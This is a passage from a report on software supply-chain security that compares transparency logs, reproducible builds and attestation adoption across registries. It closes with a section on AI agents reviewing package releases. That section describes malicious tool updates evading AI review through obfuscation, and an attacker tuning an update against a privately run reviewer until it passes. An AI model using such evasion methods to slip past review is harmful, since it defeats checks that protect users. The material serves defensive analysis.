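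| Notepad++ | Update requests | About a dozen known machines | 4 to 6 months | Updater refuses unlogged files | Official release matches, victims' files do not |

Transparency logs are most useful against an attacker who sends a secret version to selected users, but in these cases only the Notepad++ attackers clearly did this. The attackers behind M.E.Doc, ASUS, SolarWinds and xz distributed their code widely and either chose their victims afterwards or wrote the code to select them. Enforced logging would not have forced them to change that approach, though it would have helped at ASUS, where the company could have recognised files it had not released.

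The sample probably understates how common targeted updates are. Kaspersky might never have seen the Notepad++ attack if it had reached one machine instead of a dozen. Luck also played a large part in several other discoveries. For example, Freund found the xz backdoor after noticing slow logins, and a broken wipe feature on EncroChat's phones led to the discovery of that attack. Attacks without such symptoms may still be undiscovered, so the times in the table are likely to be shorter than for captures in general.

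Rebuilds are most useful when the attacker tampers with the build and leaves the source clean, as at SolarWinds. They would also have exposed the patched ASUS files and perhaps the M.E.Doc backdoor. Neither a rebuild nor a log reveals malicious code already in the source. The xz attacker at least left a difference between the archive and the repository, but the dforge-mcp attacker left none.

Neither transparency logs nor reproducible builds are fast enough on their own to prevent immediate destruction. NotPetya needed less than four hours, so a log entry or failed rebuild would have protected nobody unless it stopped clients from installing the backdoored update. But the attackers released their first backdoored update in April, more than two months before the attack. Clients would have refused it if they had required a matching rebuild and the rebuild had failed.

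The six cases are weaker evidence about a publisher whose owner or management is the captor. ASUS, EncroChat, SolarWinds and the publishers of M.E.Doc and Notepad++ all had honest staff who could have acted on a warning. xz still had its original maintainer, who regained control of the project after Freund's report. The comparison that would have worked at ASUS fails when the owner is hostile, because the captor holds the only complete list of genuine releases.

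## Surveys and usage data: what is covered and who checks

Most software publishers, like the six in the case reports, still have no log that their clients enforce. Published figures for the four steps (logging releases, requiring proof, reading the entries and rebuilding the files) are patchy. Many more publishers attest their releases than clients verify them.

### How many releases are logged

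A package with a Sigstore attestation normally has an entry in the Rekor log, so the number of attestations roughly indicates how much of a registry is logged. According to Sigstore, Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, adopted attestations in May 2024, PyPI in November 2024 and Maven Central in January 2025.

*PyPI now supports digital attestations*, a post on Python's discussion forum, reports that 20 of the 360 top packages had attestations when PyPI launched support for them. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of all uploads in 2025 included one. More than 20% of uploads came through trusted publishing, and the standard tool for trusted publishing adds attestations by default. Much of the growth therefore probably came from this default rather than from publishers deciding they wanted a log entry.

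Other counts vary widely. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the latest release of packages across four registries, including many packages that hardly anyone uses. Santos-Grueiro sampled only packages with at least four releases since April 2024.

| Population | Share with attestations or similar evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Packages on crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry | May 2026 |
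| PyPI uploads | 17% | 2025 |
| Random npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% | September 2026 |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% | September 2026 |
| Sampled RubyGems releases | 5.9% | October 2026 |
| Sampled Maven Central releases | 0.1% | October 2026 |

The higher npm figures are more relevant to most users, who mainly install popular packages. Adoption depends heavily on whether a registry requires it. Maven Central, for example, requires PGP signatures, an older kind, on every file, but almost no sampled releases had the optional Sigstore evidence 21 months after its introduction.

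### Whether clients ask for proof

The main browsers and the go command require proof of logging by default, but npm does not. Ledger's *Package attestation* explains that npm users check attestations with a separate command after installing a package, when malicious code may already have run. PyPI (2024) announced an interface that installers can use to verify attestations, but there is no sign that pip, the standard Python installer, does so by default.

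Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on pnpm's optional check for weaker evidence, and 37.1% of them exempted some releases.

Requiring attestations today would be hard for npm. If an installation needed ten popular packages, each with an independent 51.4% chance of having provenance, all ten would have it in only about one installation in 780. npm's owner, GitHub, is willing to break existing projects for security in other ways. *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running packages' installation scripts unless the user allowed them. This change limits what a malicious package can do during installation but does not establish where the package came from.

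| System | What is in a public log | Does the client require proof by default? | Known readers | Known rebuilders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers (website certificates) | Certificates the main browsers accept | Yes, in five major browsers (2026) | Monitoring services and researchers | Not applicable |
| Go | Public modules and toolchains | Yes, since version 1.13 | Source Spotter, 50.1 million entries (February 2026) | Source Spotter, all 2,672 toolchains (October 2025) |
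| npm | 51.4% of popular packages sampled (September 2026) | No | Number unknown | OSS Rebuild, for some packages |
| PyPI | 17% of uploads (2025) | Apparently not | Number unknown | OSS Rebuild, for some packages |
| Maven Central | 0.1% of releases sampled (October 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Reproducible Central, share unknown |
| Debian | No log in general use | No | Not applicable | Five or six (May 2026) |
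| Android | Pixel system images and Google's own apps; other apps unknown | No | Number unknown | IzzyOnDroid, 66.7% of its apps match (June 2026) |
| Apple | Private Cloud Compute; other software unknown | Yes, for that service | Number unknown | None outside Apple |
| Windows | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The browser row covers websites' certificates, not the browsers' own updates. Firefox rejects website certificates that aren't logged, but Mozilla's documentation describes an updater that relies only on signatures. Windows has the largest gap in the data, as there appear to be no published figures for any of the four steps.

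### Debian's blocking rule

On 9 May 2026 Debian's release team changed the program that moves packages into testing, the branch that becomes the next stable release. It now holds back new packages that rebuilders cannot reproduce and updates to packages that were reproducible but no longer are.

Levsen said in his Hamburg talk that Debian's release team wants every package to be reproducible, but will not yet remove one from testing for an old failure. Maintainers can also ask for an exception, and Gevers wants them to explain why they cannot fix the problem. The team already exempts the small packages used by Debian's installer, and it can ignore results for particular types of processor.

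The rule makes it harder for a captor to make a package unreproducible in preparation for an attack. The first unreproducible release would now be kept out of Debian's testing distribution unless the captor could persuade the release team to grant an exception. But the rule does not cover security updates to the stable release, and because Debian applies it on its own servers, someone who captured those servers could turn it off.

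Levsen (2026), in *bits from the release team (Debian)*, expects that all 42,000 of Debian's source packages can be made reproducible on eight types of processor in only a few more years. Levsen calls full reproducibility "a political decision", since Debian can require it and temporarily exempt essential packages that fail.

### Who reads and who rebuilds

Nobody publishes a count of the people who monitor Rekor. Trail of Bits modelled its proposed alert service on GopherWatch, which notifies Go users about new versions of a module. Sigstore now offers a copy of the log that researchers can search as a database. These tools make the log easier to read, but their existence is not evidence that many maintainers use them.

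There is better evidence that people read the records after an attack. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that attestations helped responders trace malicious activity during and after the attack on Ultralytics, a Python computer vision project.

Rebuilders are also scarce. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist, even for software that already builds reproducibly.

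Finding the right source is a common obstacle. Solarin and colleagues found that between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid link to a source repository. Equipment was much less of a problem, since they tested 34,005 packages on a single 48-core server. In a separate comparison of 600 widely used packages, their automated method verified 331 and OSS Rebuild verified 158. Their method counted some packages with small differences as matches, but the result suggests that registries could rebuild many more packages without writing instructions for each one.

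Packages with attestations were much easier to verify, mostly because projects that use attestations have better release practices. Solarin and colleagues found that the recorded source information itself raised the share of packages they could verify by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### What practitioners say

*An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) reports interviews with 18 practitioners from 13 organisations. All 18 said their organisations signed their final products. Only two, both from the same organisation, mentioned verifying the build's signature before deployment. Three considered signatures when choosing outside code. One engineer did not think "much would really happen" if a colleague stopped signing code changes.

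Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, interviewed 17 practitioners about Sigstore. The practitioners liked how easy it was to sign, and three named its public log, Rekor, as an advantage. Eight used Rekor, three of them only in trials. Some worried that a public log would expose details of private software, and one complained about the effort of monitoring it. The researchers then spent five months asking Sigstore users to complete a survey and got seven usable responses.

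The two papers probably draw on the same interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both teams conducted 18 interviews, recruited first from the same conference's organising committee, and produced 506 coded notes.

Reproducible builds have a similar problem with motivation. In 2023 Fourné and colleagues interviewed 24 contributors to the Reproducible Builds project. According to a summary by Wilde and colleagues, the contributors described technical difficulties, poor documentation and limited awareness. Wilde and colleagues also contacted the maintainers of 50 projects that use Intel's protected hardware and interviewed 12 developers, only one of whom treated reproducibility as a priority.

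For *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Williams and Migues (2025) interviewed 61 practitioners at nine companies with established security programmes. They scored each company's progress on 73 tasks from 0 (no activity) to 1 (full adoption). Reproducible builds scored 0.03, and delivering provenance to customers scored 0.08. If these are simple averages, the 0.03 could result from one company running a pilot and the other eight doing nothing.

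*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) analyses users' problem reports from five signing systems and finds verification among the areas most often affected. These reports come only from people who tried the tools, so they cannot show how many people never tried them.

Self-reports help explain why people skip a check, but they cannot establish how common the check is. These samples are small, and most participants worked in security or had volunteered to discuss it. People may also exaggerate how carefully they work. Both biases would make verification look more common than it is, so the low figures probably don't understate it.

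### Why the gaps persist

Publishers pay for logging and reproducible builds, but the benefits go mostly to users who will never notice them. Williams and Migues describe companies choosing from a long list of security tasks with limited time and money. A publisher that gets no visible benefit from a matching rebuild has good reason to put other tasks first.

When a strict check blocks a genuine release, the client's developers get complaints straight away, while the attack it might prevent may never happen. This makes an optional check much easier to introduce than a compulsory one.

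Vendors have even less reason to enforce logging on their own updates, because they then can't ship an urgent fix when the log is down, and they create evidence that others can use against them. The most successful enforcement mostly constrains other parties. Browser makers constrain certificate authorities, and Google's Go client constrains module authors and code hosts. Apple and WhatsApp are partial exceptions. They enforce logs for their own AI servers, perhaps because they need to persuade people to send private data there.

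The law does little to change these incentives. No law in force appears to require public logging of releases or reproducible builds. Levsen notes that US policy from 2021 required lists of software components for government purchases but only recommended reproducible builds. Williams and Migues describe the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act as introducing mandatory security requirements with significant fines. However, a general duty to develop software securely does not require letting outsiders verify each release.

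Much of the remaining work falls to very few people. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, helped by a handful of volunteers and outside reporters. They handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, and PyPI says they handled 66% within four hours and 92% within a day. That is quick for such a small team but can still be too slow. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) reports that users downloaded compromised versions of LiteLLM, a library for connecting to AI models, 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined them.

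### Can AI systems read every release?

AI systems could review much of the code that people don't read. *CHASE* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that check Python packages for malicious code in a median of 273 seconds per package. PyPI received about 3.9 million files in 2025. If the average time per file were also 273 seconds, about 34 analyses running in parallel, day and night, could cover them all.

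False alarms matter more than speed at this scale. The agents wrongly flagged 2 of 2,475 harmless packages, or 0.08%. GuardDog, an older scanner, wrongly flagged 206 of 2,500.

| Reviewer | False alarm rate | False alarms per year on 3.9 million files |
|---|---|---|
| CHASE | 0.08% | About 3,150 |
| GuardDog | 8.2% | About 321,000 |

Even the better rate would produce about nine false alarms a day. That is more in a year than the number of malware reports PyPI handled in 2025, but it is manageable with more staff or a second AI review. Other results have been worse. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites studies in which language models found threats but raised many false alarms and gave inconsistent answers. Models have improved since then, so these rates may be out of date.

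Comparing each release with the last one narrows the search for malicious changes. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this on updates to tools used by AI agents. A strict limit on how much a file could change blocked all three attack targets but also 22 of 40 legitimate updates, including every one that added a feature. A looser limit let through all the legitimate updates but also two of the three attack targets. AI review of the code did much better, rejecting 98.3% of readable malicious updates on average.

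The attacks still worked against AI review when the attacker obfuscated the code, or disguised what it does. Another scanner rejected all three obfuscated attack targets, but it also rejected all 20 legitimate updates obfuscated in the same way. Refusing unreadable code may be a reasonable rule for open-source software, where a matching rebuild would confirm that the readable source produced the released file. With closed software, outsiders get only machine code, so the rule would block nearly all of it.

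An AI reviewer's warning also helps only if someone acts on it. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) describes a system that found 54 malicious packages. It identified one package with a backdoor on 19 September 2025, and PyPI confirmed and removed it three days later.

The published error rates are also a poor guide to how well AI review would catch a careful captor, who can run the same AI reviewer privately and revise the update until it passes. Using several different models would make this harder, and reviewers could keep rechecking old releases as models improve. But reviewers that all rely on one company's model are likely to miss the same flaw, and whoever captures that company might be able to make them miss it.
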